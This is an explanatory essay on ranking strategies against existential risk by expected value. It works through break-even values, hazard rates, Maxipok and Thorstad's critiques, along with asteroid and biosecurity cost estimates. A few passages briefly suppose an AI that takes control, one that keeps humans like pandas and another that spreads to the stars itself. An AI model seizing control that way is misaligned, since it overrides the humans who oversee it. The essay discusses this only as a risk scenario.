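# Comparing strategies against existential risk by expected value, and the problem of thresholds

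## What is compared, and how expected value compares it

An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or a future technology that goes badly wrong could end human history or permanently spoil it. A government or foundation could spend money against such threats in quite different ways. It could improve control of one hazard, for example by securing laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It could also try to slow a technology down, store food and seed so that survivors of a disaster could rebuild, or strengthen institutions that later generations will have to rely on. Money spent on one of these can't be spent on the others, so the funder needs some way to rank them.

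In ordinary policy, people can often find out what works by trying it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, recommends research, pilot studies and evaluations of earlier schemes as ways to reduce uncertainty. Nobody can run a pilot study on human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that named such threats, that our approach to them "cannot be one of trial-and-error", since nobody would be left to learn from the error. Engineers can test whether a filter stops a virus or whether grain keeps for ten years, but no experiment will show which does more for humanity's chances. To compare them, people use models of what might happen under each strategy, how likely it is and how good it would be.

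### Outcomes, probabilities and the baseline

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), lists three kinds of failure besides extinction: humanity might stagnate forever, reach full technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape but later ruin itself. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper from the research group Forethought, adds the case of an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans preserve giant pandas.

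The word "permanent" also excludes many disasters. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. How large a loss must be to count as "drastic" remains vague, but this is less of a problem here because a model that gives every outcome its own value can be used to compare strategies without settling exactly where catastrophe begins.

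Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Treasury's guidance uses the same method for uncertain costs and benefits, but warns that estimating the probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". An official estimating how many people will use a service on a given day can look at past days, but the probability of an existential catastrophe is mostly a reasoned degree of belief. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the test was still risky in the sense that matters for a decision, because the people deciding did not know that.

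An action's value is the difference it makes relative to a baseline, which is what would happen without the action. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the baseline as the case where a person simply wastes the time or money under their control. By this definition, a useful action can have less value than it appears to. If a foundation builds a vaccine plant that the government was going to build two years later, the value of the foundation's action is only the benefit of having the plant two years earlier.

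### How hazards add up

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it stands at 1 percent a month for a year. The twelve months add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is a little lower, since a world that ends in March cannot end again in June:

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113, or about 11 percent.

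The gap between 12 and 11 percent hardly matters, but it grows over time. After ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard is 1.2, which can't be a probability, while the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent.

In general, the probability of survival equals e raised to minus the cumulative hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and survival, infer that if the hazard rate stays constant, however low, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the rate falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. For instance, if the rate is 1 percent a month in the first year and halves each year after that, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.24 and the chance of survival is 79 percent.

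The source of a risk matters as well as its size. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example, since unless someone deflects them, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029. Transition risk, which the entry also calls step risk, comes from moving to a new level of technology, however long the move takes. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as examples a frontier virology laboratory and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

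State risk is a standing reason to leave the dangerous state sooner. Transition risk is not by default a reason to hurry or to wait, and delay helps only if people use the time to make the step safer. One technology can bring both risks. A new pathogen, for example, poses transition risk during the first experiments with it and state risk during the years when many people know how to make it.

### Two strategies on one scale

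Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival. A surviving future is worth 100, in arbitrary units, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The baseline expected value is then 0.80 × 100 = 80. A foundation can afford one of two strategies, which cost the same.

Strategy A, perhaps a network that detects new diseases early, raises the probability of survival to 81 percent. Expected value becomes 81, a gain of 1. Strategy B, perhaps the reform of a lasting international institution, leaves survival where it was and makes a surviving future 2 percent better. Expected value becomes 0.80 × 102 = 81.6, a gain of 1.6. So B wins. (B produces a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is given that no existential catastrophe occurs; *Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that separates this part of an action's value from the part that comes through survival.)

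Both strategies are more ambitious than they look. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent means lowering the cumulative hazard from about 0.223 to about 0.211, so A has to remove roughly one eighteenth of all the existential risk that humanity will ever face. B has to make the whole of the surviving future better, including the parts thousands of years away. It is strange to expect this of an institutional reform, which later governments may undo or might have passed anyway a decade later.

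Persistence is how long the effect of an action lasts before it fades or would have come about anyway. If only half of B's effect persists, B yields 0.8, which is less than A's 1. The result is the same whether "half" means that the improvement is certain to cover half of the future's value or has an even chance of covering all of it. A break-even value is the value of an uncertain input at which two strategies have the same expected value and their ranking changes. Here the break-even persistence is 62.5 percent, because 1.6 times 0.625 equals 1.

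A comparison is decision-relevant when its result could change the choice. If the advisers' estimates of persistence run from 70 to 95 percent, B wins on every estimate, so resolving their disagreement would not change the foundation's choice. If the estimates run from 40 to 80 percent, the ranking depends on which estimate is right, and the disagreement is worth resolving. A point estimate of 65 percent is not much help on its own, because it puts B ahead by only 0.04, which is too small a lead to trust. It is more useful to find the level of persistence at which the ranking changes and then ask which side of it the evidence favours.

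The other inputs have break-even values too, if one varies each of them alone:

| Input | In the example | Break-even value | A is better when the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of B's effect that persists | 100% | 62.5% | lower |
| Improvement that B makes | 2% | 1.25% | lower |
| Rise in survival from A | 1 point | 1.6 points | higher |
| Probability of survival at baseline | 80% | 50% | lower |
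| Value of a surviving future | 100 | none | (no effect) |

As the last row shows, the value of a surviving future cancels when A and B are compared, because it multiplies both gains. B beats A by the same ratio whether that future holds ten billion lives or ten million billion. The size of the future does matter when the foundation compares A with a hospital, whose benefits do not grow with it.

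Varying one input at a time also hides that the persistence B needs to match A depends on baseline survival. If baseline survival is 60 percent instead of 80, B needs a persistence of 83 percent, so someone more pessimistic about survival should demand more evidence that B will last.

Governments routinely calculate break-even values, which the Treasury calls switching values. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a worked example for an invented project called Option Willow. In present values, Willow has benefits of £3,540,000 and costs of £2,958,000, a net gain of £582,000. If the initial investment rises from £2,000,000 to £2,582,000, an overrun of 29 percent, the net gain falls to zero. If equipment costs are 40 percent above forecast, the net gain is still £432,000. On the same figures, equipment costs would have to reach about two and a half times the forecast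 to eliminate it. When time for checking is short, it is therefore more useful to check the investment estimate than the equipment estimate.

Estimates of existential risk vary far more widely than that. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates the break-even value of the long-run future, at which the extinction risk from a year of science cancels out the benefits. This value is measured in years of life for a population of today's size at today's standard of living. Estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, imply an extinction risk of 0.00016 percent a year in a coming period of technological danger. At that risk, the break-even value is between about 19,000 and 91,000 such years, depending on how the model treats health. Domain experts' estimate of the risk is about 150 times higher, which lowers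 the break-even value to between 95 and 472 years.

So for someone who values the long-run future at 10,000 years, science comes out ahead with the superforecasters' figure and behind with the experts'. For someone who values it at ten million years, science comes out behind with both figures, so they don't need to decide which group to believe for this comparison.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

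People use the word "threshold" for three different things. A causal threshold is a point in the world at which a small change in a cause produces a large change in the outcome, as when one more vote carries a treaty. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the possibility that a society that passes some ethical level might drift towards a near-best future, much as an object that passes a critical point in a planet's gravitational field is captured, though the paper finds this doubtful. A break-even value is a point in a model at which the recommendation changes, as it does when B's persistence slips from 63 to 62 percent. A foundation that sticks with B at 62 percent gives up only 0.008 of a unit, whereas a treaty campaign that falls one vote short may lose everything it worked for. A probability cut-off is part of a decision rule that treats probabilities below some level as zero. Someone who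 ignores every chance smaller than one in a million must justify that number on other grounds, because it comes from neither the world nor the model.

### Where the main views part

Much of the disagreement about strategy is about which numbers in the A-and-B example are realistic. Bostrom argues that, as a rule of thumb, people who act for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which favours strategies like A. Sceptics reply that the 100 is far too high, because if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, surviving the present danger brings only a short reprieve. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, strategies like B can rival A, since values and institutions that take hold this century might last for an extremely long time.

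Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weighs the cost of protection against its value to people alive now, leaving out the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, so a strategy of slowing all technology down to improve the chance of survival could reduce it instead. Some critics object to multiplying probabilities by values and summing the results. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines how scientists defended the safety of an experiment, argues that reasonable people are averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone can be less acceptable to them than the certain loss of the same expected number of lives.

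## The view that survival comes first

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of what their descendants would have. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war. They would be right if only the number of deaths mattered, since with eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more.

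Beckstead, Singer and Wage make the same point by looking backwards. If humanity had died out long ago, the greatest loss would have been all the people who have lived since and everything they achieved. The worst part of extinction now would likewise be the lost opportunity, since the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. They acknowledge that some people reject this reasoning because they think nobody benefits from being brought into existence. On that view, most of the disaster would already have happened in the first war.

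Parfit's comparison also depends on the survivors' prospects. If the remaining 1 percent had only an even chance of ever rebuilding, the war that killed 99 percent would destroy half of the future in expectation. So people who put survival first can worry about disasters that fall well short of extinction, but mainly because those disasters lower the chance of recovery.

### How much delay a point of risk is worth

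In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked whether a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should try to make technology advance faster or more safely. He started with the case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Each star could therefore power 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

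The argument also holds without simulated minds. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, a one-second delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion (10^13) potential lives. On these figures, someone who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any philanthropist.

But this assumes that settlement happens at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change when settlement happens by only years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

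Suppose a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1 percent of that value in expectation. A delay of 10 million years removes 1 percent of the time, so the two cancel. The acceptable delay is longer if the galaxies last longer, or if survival is uncertain to begin with, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. With a baseline survival chance of 80 percent, the break-even delay is 12.5 million years.

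People could only cause much shorter delays. Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, so a policy that holds technology back by a decade is worth it if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in a hundred million.

The number of lives cancels here too, so someone who estimates 10^13 lives a second should accept the same delay as someone who estimates 10^29. The result depends on how long the future is compared with the delay. This may be why later authors, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, typically use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failing to expand, although he coined it for the loss from expanding late.

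Bostrom thought that the conclusion also holds for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that enough of what they value adds up across lives and that they do not discount the future too heavily. The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom judged this to be roughly as bad as world poverty or disease, and so "very important but not completely dominating". If living people also have some chance of surviving long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, they have a reason to want speed, since they may die of old age first. Only someone who counts all possible future lives should always choose safety over speed.

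### Maxipok

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom turned this conclusion into a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The rule makes no distinction between a barely acceptable future and a superb one. Bostrom accepts this because of his view about which futures are likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad, and less useful if they are spread evenly between the two. Extinction clearly belongs with the very bad. As for the very good, he suggested that many civilisations that start out good enough would approach the best possible course over time.

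If he is right, most attempts to improve the surviving future only speed up what would have happened anyway. The foundation is choosing between the disease-detection network, worth 1 unit, and the institutional reform, worth 1.6 if its whole effect lasts. If the future lasts a million years and society would reach the same point without the reform after 10,000, the improvement covers only 1 percent of the future, and the reform is worth 0.016. The reform would be worth more than the network only if society took more than 625,000 years to catch up. Someone who expects good futures to converge like this therefore has little reason to fund the reform, though critics of Maxipok doubt that they do converge.

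In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives a reason for putting survival first that does not require good futures to converge. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributes almost all of this risk to human activity, and puts the chance of a catastrophe from natural hazards at about one in ten thousand. If the total risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord therefore wants humanity to reach "existential security", where risk is low and stays low, and only then take its time working out what kind of future to build. People who disagree about the best future can agree on this order, because nobody can correct a mistake about values after a catastrophe has made it permanent. Ord also gives non-utilitarian reasons, such as a debt to the past generations who handed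 civilisation on.

### One score for every strategy

Maxipok makes comparison much simpler, because strategies as different as a telescope and a treaty can be ranked on one scale without deciding how good the future will be. A strategy's score is the amount by which it reduces the probability of existential catastrophe, and dividing that by its cost gives the reduction per dollar. The usual unit is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, for instance, estimates the cost of asteroid defence per 0.01 percent of extinction probability removed, assuming that the defence costs $250 million a year and stops half of the threatening objects.

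Cost per year of life is a closely related measure, but it requires an estimate of how much future there is to lose. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, applied it to a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids, which would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction over the century. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, for a total of 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. The system would save half of one millionth of that in expectation, or 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each.

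In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) updated the estimate using the detection programme that astronomers had carried out, which cost about $600 million. Before the search, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumed that such an impact has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and that early detection gives humanity a 1-in-20 chance of averting the damage. If humanity stays on Earth and has 10^14 lives ahead of it, the programme saved lives at about $18,000 each.

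Matheny's figure comes to $175 for a life of 70 years. The newer estimate is about a hundred times higher, even though its programme was far cheaper. The 1 percent and the 1 in 20 more than account for the gap. Newberry offers the 1 in 20 as a placeholder, since nobody has averted an impact.

Newberry also calculated what the programme achieves if asteroids cannot cause extinction. An object between 1 and 10 kilometres across is far more likely to hit than a larger one, at about 1 in 5,000 per century, and might kill 1.9 billion people. Counting only those deaths, the programme costs $31,600 per life saved, less than twice the cost per life when the whole Earth-bound future is included. Including future lives makes a much larger difference only if there are far more of them. If humanity fills the Solar System, with 10^27 lives to come, each dollar saves about 500 million lives. Under maxipok,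 preventing the 1.9 billion deaths counts for nothing unless the impact would also have made an existential catastrophe more likely.

### Biosecurity, and what drives the estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated that it would cost $250 billion to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed they would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by only 1 percent, because anyone who set out to kill everybody would probably design the disease to defeat medicine.

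Millett and Snyder-Beattie could not determine the size of the risk from any record of past extinctions, so they estimated it in three ways. The first estimate came from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2 percent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 percent from a natural one. The second began with a study of laboratory accidents in the United States. They doubled the study's figure to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a proportion they called "somewhat arbitrary". This gave an annual risk between 1.6 × 10^−8 and 8 × 10^−7.

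Their third method extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which follow a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about a third as likely. If this pattern holds far beyond anything on record, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of those extreme attacks lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 × 10^−6. The same method gives 5 × 10^−7 for biological warfare.

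With 10^16 years of life at stake, the health programme costs between 12.5 cents and $1,600 per year of life. The three methods use the same future and the same 1 percent reduction in risk, so the whole range, a factor of more than 12,000, comes from their different estimates of the probability of extinction. Preventing ordinary biological disasters, those that kill tens of thousands of people, costs at least $250,000 per year of life by the same method. Preventing extinction is therefore more cost-effective even on the lowest estimate of the risk, but only because so many future years of life are at stake.

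Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with future benefits discounted at 5 percent a year, which removes nearly all of the distant future's value. With the survey's probabilities, the cost is $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, still below the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept for health care. The cost rises to between $190,000 and $500,000 with the power law, and to between $330,000 and $16 million with the laboratory estimate, so under either of these two methods ordinary health care is a better use of the money.

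Converted into basis points, the estimates for asteroids and disease can be compared directly:

| Strategy and source of the risk estimate | Cost | Basis points removed over about a century | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health systems, conference survey | $250 billion | 0.05 to 2 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Health systems, power law | $250 billion | 0.005 to 0.014 | $18 to $50 trillion |
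| Health systems, laboratory study | $250 billion | 0.00016 to 0.008 | $31 to $1,600 trillion |
| Asteroid defence, Matheny | $20 billion | 0.005 | $4 trillion |
| Asteroid detection, Newberry | $600 million | 0.0000033 | $180 trillion |

Health systems are 32 times better value than Matheny's asteroid defence if the survey's estimate for engineered pandemics is right, but at least four times worse if the power-law estimate is. Comparing them on a single scale does not settle which to fund while the probabilities are this uncertain, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves wanted more research on the risks before anyone spent large sums.

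Two strategies against the same hazard are easier to compare. The unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff in 2017 and cost under $1 million a year. Another $1 million a year for a century would total $100 million, or 1/2,500 of the cost of the health programme. To be as cost-effective as that programme, the extra money would have to remove one part in 250,000 of the extinction risk from disease. The probability of extinction cancels because both strategies reduce the same risk. A funder therefore doesn't need to settle whether the survey or the power law is right before asking whether more staff would achieve that reduction.

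### The defence from lasting effects

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives a different defence of putting extinction first. She had noticed that many longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the very distant future, now worked on dangers that need not kill anyone, such as extreme concentration of power. She favours work on preventing extinction because the effects of what people do usually fade, often within years and almost always over millennia. Laws get repealed, for example, and dictators die. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it is one of the few things people can do now that might predictably matter in trillions of years.

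This argument allows futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in value, unlike Bostrom's argument from two kinds of future. It assumes only that nobody today can reliably influence which of those futures happens. It also favours particular work, such as defences against pandemics that could kill everyone. In AI, Hutchinson thinks it favours reducing the risk from systems whose goals diverge from ours over reducing the risk of human misuse, because people who seize power usually find other people useful.

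She has doubts about the defence. Advanced AI might let a dictator live indefinitely, and past failures to cause lasting change may be poor evidence about a world that AI has transformed. She now gives risks short of extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, though she is still unsure that they are in the same range as extinction risks.

In reply to Hutchinson, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance that some event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He reasoned that an AI that took over would spread there itself, and that another technological species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed off humans. He estimated a more than 50 percent chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. He accepted that this second figure would be lower if it covered only changes with predictable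 effects, but not by enough to alter his conclusion. These are estimates of how likely such events are, whereas Hutchinson's argument is about how much a person can influence the future. Even if an event is likely, funding can't improve its outcome if nobody can steer it.

Another commenter, Ben Millwood, questioned whether the benefits of preventing extinction last longer than those of other achievements. They are permanent only if risk is high now and later falls to a very low level, which is the time of perils hypothesis. People who expect risk to fall often point to space settlement, since a single disaster could not easily reach everyone. Millwood replied that settlement might preserve ideas and social structures in the same way, in which case extinction would not be the only thing worth preventing before settlement begins.

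## The view that reducing risk is worth much less than it seems

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect less benefit from spending to reduce it, although they usually take the high risk as a reason to spend more. He reasons that a civilisation that faces the same danger in every later century probably has a short future, so saving it today saves only that short future. He does not object to expected value, and he counts future lives in full.

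### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, the chance of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

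v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only 4v if the risk is 20 percent a century, which Thorstad uses as the pessimist's figure, and 999v if the risk is 0.1 percent a century.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. This raises the chance of getting through the century by fr. Getting through is worth this century's value plus everything that follows, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. So the cut is worth

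fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving it is worth the same whether it is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 percent adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth 5v, so the reduction is worth 0.5v. Halving a risk of 2 percent adds only one point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the reduction is again worth 0.5v. When the risk is higher, halving it improves the chance of survival by more, but the future it protects is worth proportionally less in this model.

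On this view, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v, the value of one century of civilisation. If the risk is 20 percent, reducing it by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, as much as five more years of civilisation. Bostrom valued the same reduction at 1 percent of a future lasting a billion years or more.

Still, v is large. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of life, and a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 100 billion of those years. If $250 billion bought that cut, each year of life would cost $2.50. But an action that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth only one year of life, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. He accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but doubts that it is astronomically more valuable than other good work.

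### Growing value and lasting cuts

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so perhaps it is fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. Cutting the risk from r to r − f is worth fv/r. Going from 20 percent to 19 is worth 0.05v, while going from 2 percent to 1 is worth 0.5v. By this measure, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is high.

A pessimist might reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. If the Nth century is worth N times v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times v, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². With N³ the value is fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³. Cubic growth could come from settlers who spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, since the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Thorstad's values for a 10 percent cut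 are:

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises every estimate of the value of reducing risk, but it raises optimists' estimates far more. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent should value the same proportional cut about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20 percent.

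Exponential growth can make the sum infinite. If the risk is 20 percent a century, value has to grow by at least a quarter each century, or a little over 0.2 percent a year. That rate is modest, but it has to continue for ever. Thorstad calculates that if income per head grew at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. He adds that becoming a million times richer does not make someone a million times better off.

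The other hope is that people today could reduce later risks as well. Suppose an institution removes all existential risk for a thousand years, after which the old risk returns. Humanity gains exactly ten safe centuries, worth 10v. If instead an action cuts risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

A permanent 10 percent cut lowers a risk of 20 percent to 18 percent and raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of v. A permanent 90 percent cut adds 45v. The gain grows without limit as f approaches 1, so permanently removing nearly all risk would be enormously valuable, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could remove all of it.

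### Three mistakes in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies this reasoning to well-known estimates of the value of reducing risk. He objects to their use of cumulative risk, their neglect of background risk and their assumptions about population.

Bostrom (2013) imagines one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. But this holds only if the cut is to cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any point in the billion years. For humanity to have one chance in 100 million of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimist's figure, and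 no generation can keep it that low alone. If people now run a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

Background risk is the risk from all the dangers that an action doesn't reduce. A civilisation that escapes a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. If the total risk is 20 percent a century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's example falls from 10^16 to four billion. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected 50 lives.

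Thorstad also recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for their $250 billion health programme. On their power-law estimate, the programme removes 1 percent of an extinction risk of between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, and each year of life costs $18 to $50. Thorstad keeps their inputs except the length of the future, which they put at 10,000 centuries with ten billion people alive. At a total risk of 20 percent, surviving this century is worth only five centuries, or 5 × 10^12 years of life. For the lower estimate of the disease risk, the programme saves

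0.01 × (5 × 10^−5) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.5 million years of life,

at $100,000 each. For the higher estimate, the cost is about $35,000. The programme has become 2,000 times less cost-effective, a fall of 3.3 orders of magnitude, entirely because five centuries have replaced 10,000. With a total risk of 1 percent, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000, about a hundred times the original.

If the programme reduced risk from disease by 1 percent in every future century, the cost at 20 percent total risk would be only $7,100 to $20,000. But $250 billion pays for only one century of the programme, so the higher figures seem fairer.

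Thorstad's benchmark is $100 per year of life, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for the best global health work. On the original figures, the health programme costs less than this. On the revised figures, it costs at least 350 times as much as the benchmark if the total risk is 20 percent, and 18 to 50 times as much if the total risk is 1 percent. At a total risk of 20 percent, removing one basis point of risk this century saves 500 million years of life, so it is as cost-effective as global health work only if it costs $50 billion or less. The asteroid and disease programmes that Matheny, Newberry, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assessed all cost more than that per basis point, and the lowest figure was $125 billion. At a total risk of 1 percent, the limit is $1 trillion.

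Thorstad objects that the population estimates treat the number of people a place could support as the number who will live there. William MacAskill's example of ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years gives 5 × 10^16 future lives. But women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the average in many countries is well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is about two million times fewer than in MacAskill's example, even before accounting for background risk.

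A projection that assumes present family sizes will last for millennia does not deserve much trust. For example, groups with high birth rates might grow until they reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children do not reliably inherit their parents' wish for a large family. But his argument does not require the projection to be right, because a population could recover from its decline and still stay far below the limit the planet could support.

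Thorstad makes the same point with a much more optimistic model, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It compares two ways to spend $1 million. One provides 10,000 healthy years of life for certain, and the other slightly raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, after which settlers spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The second option has the higher expected value if the later extinction risk is below about 1.34 percent a century. Thorstad assumes instead that each colony grows for a thousand years before its people move on to a star five light years away, which lowers the break-even risk to about 0.145 percent a century.

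### Whether a population recovers

If birth rates determine how many people will live in the future, extinction may not be the only disaster with a permanent effect. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, score a disaster by dividing the share of all present and future lives it destroys by the share of present lives it destroys. Extinction destroys 100 percent of both, so it scores 1.

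If governments already protect people alive now as efficiently as they can, an extra dollar buys the same present benefit whichever disaster it goes towards preventing. A donor who cares equally about all generations should therefore help prevent the disaster whose long-run damage is largest relative to its immediate damage. This reasoning is weaker if governments neglect extinction for reasons other than protecting people alive now efficiently, because cheap ways to prevent it may then remain.

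A disaster's score depends on what determines how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. If half the people die, each survivor has twice as much land, grows richer and can afford more children, so the population grows back to the old limit. The disaster's score is therefore well below 1, and close to 0 if nearly all future generations live after the recovery. In this model, extinction is uniquely bad because it is the only loss of people from which the population can't recover.

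If social norms about family size determine births, the survivors have the same number of children as before. Losing half the population now then halves every later generation, at least until the norms change, so the score is 1. This would reverse Parfit's conclusion about the two nuclear wars. The war that kills 99 percent of people would destroy 99 percent of the future, and killing everyone would destroy only 1 percent more.

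In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study birth rates, a disaster affects births in two opposing ways. Survivors have more machinery and buildings per person, so they are wealthier and can afford more children. But labour is scarcer and wages are higher, so parents lose more income when they take time away from work. With Alexandrie and Eden's figures, the wealth effect is stronger when a disaster kills less than 13 percent of the population, and the population partly recovers. After larger disasters the wage effect is stronger, and the long-run loss is proportionally greater than the initial one. The score is highest for a disaster that kills about 35 percent, so preventing such a disaster could be more cost-effective than preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden warn that this result is uncertain.

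A nuclear war might kill half the people and destroy half the capital. Wages and wealth per person would then stay the same, so in the Barro-Becker model the survivors would have no economic reason to change how many children they have. The population would permanently be half as large as it would have been without the war.

Alexandrie and Eden therefore consider combining saving lives with adding capital. Preventing a death from malaria costs about $5,000, and giving the survivor an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. At $45,000 a life, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life, which permanently enlarges a world population of eight billion by about 2.75 × 10^-13 of its size. If 10^24 future lives increase by the same fraction, the $100 adds 2.75 × 10^11 lives. That is about a thousand times as many as Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimated for $100 spent on biosecurity.

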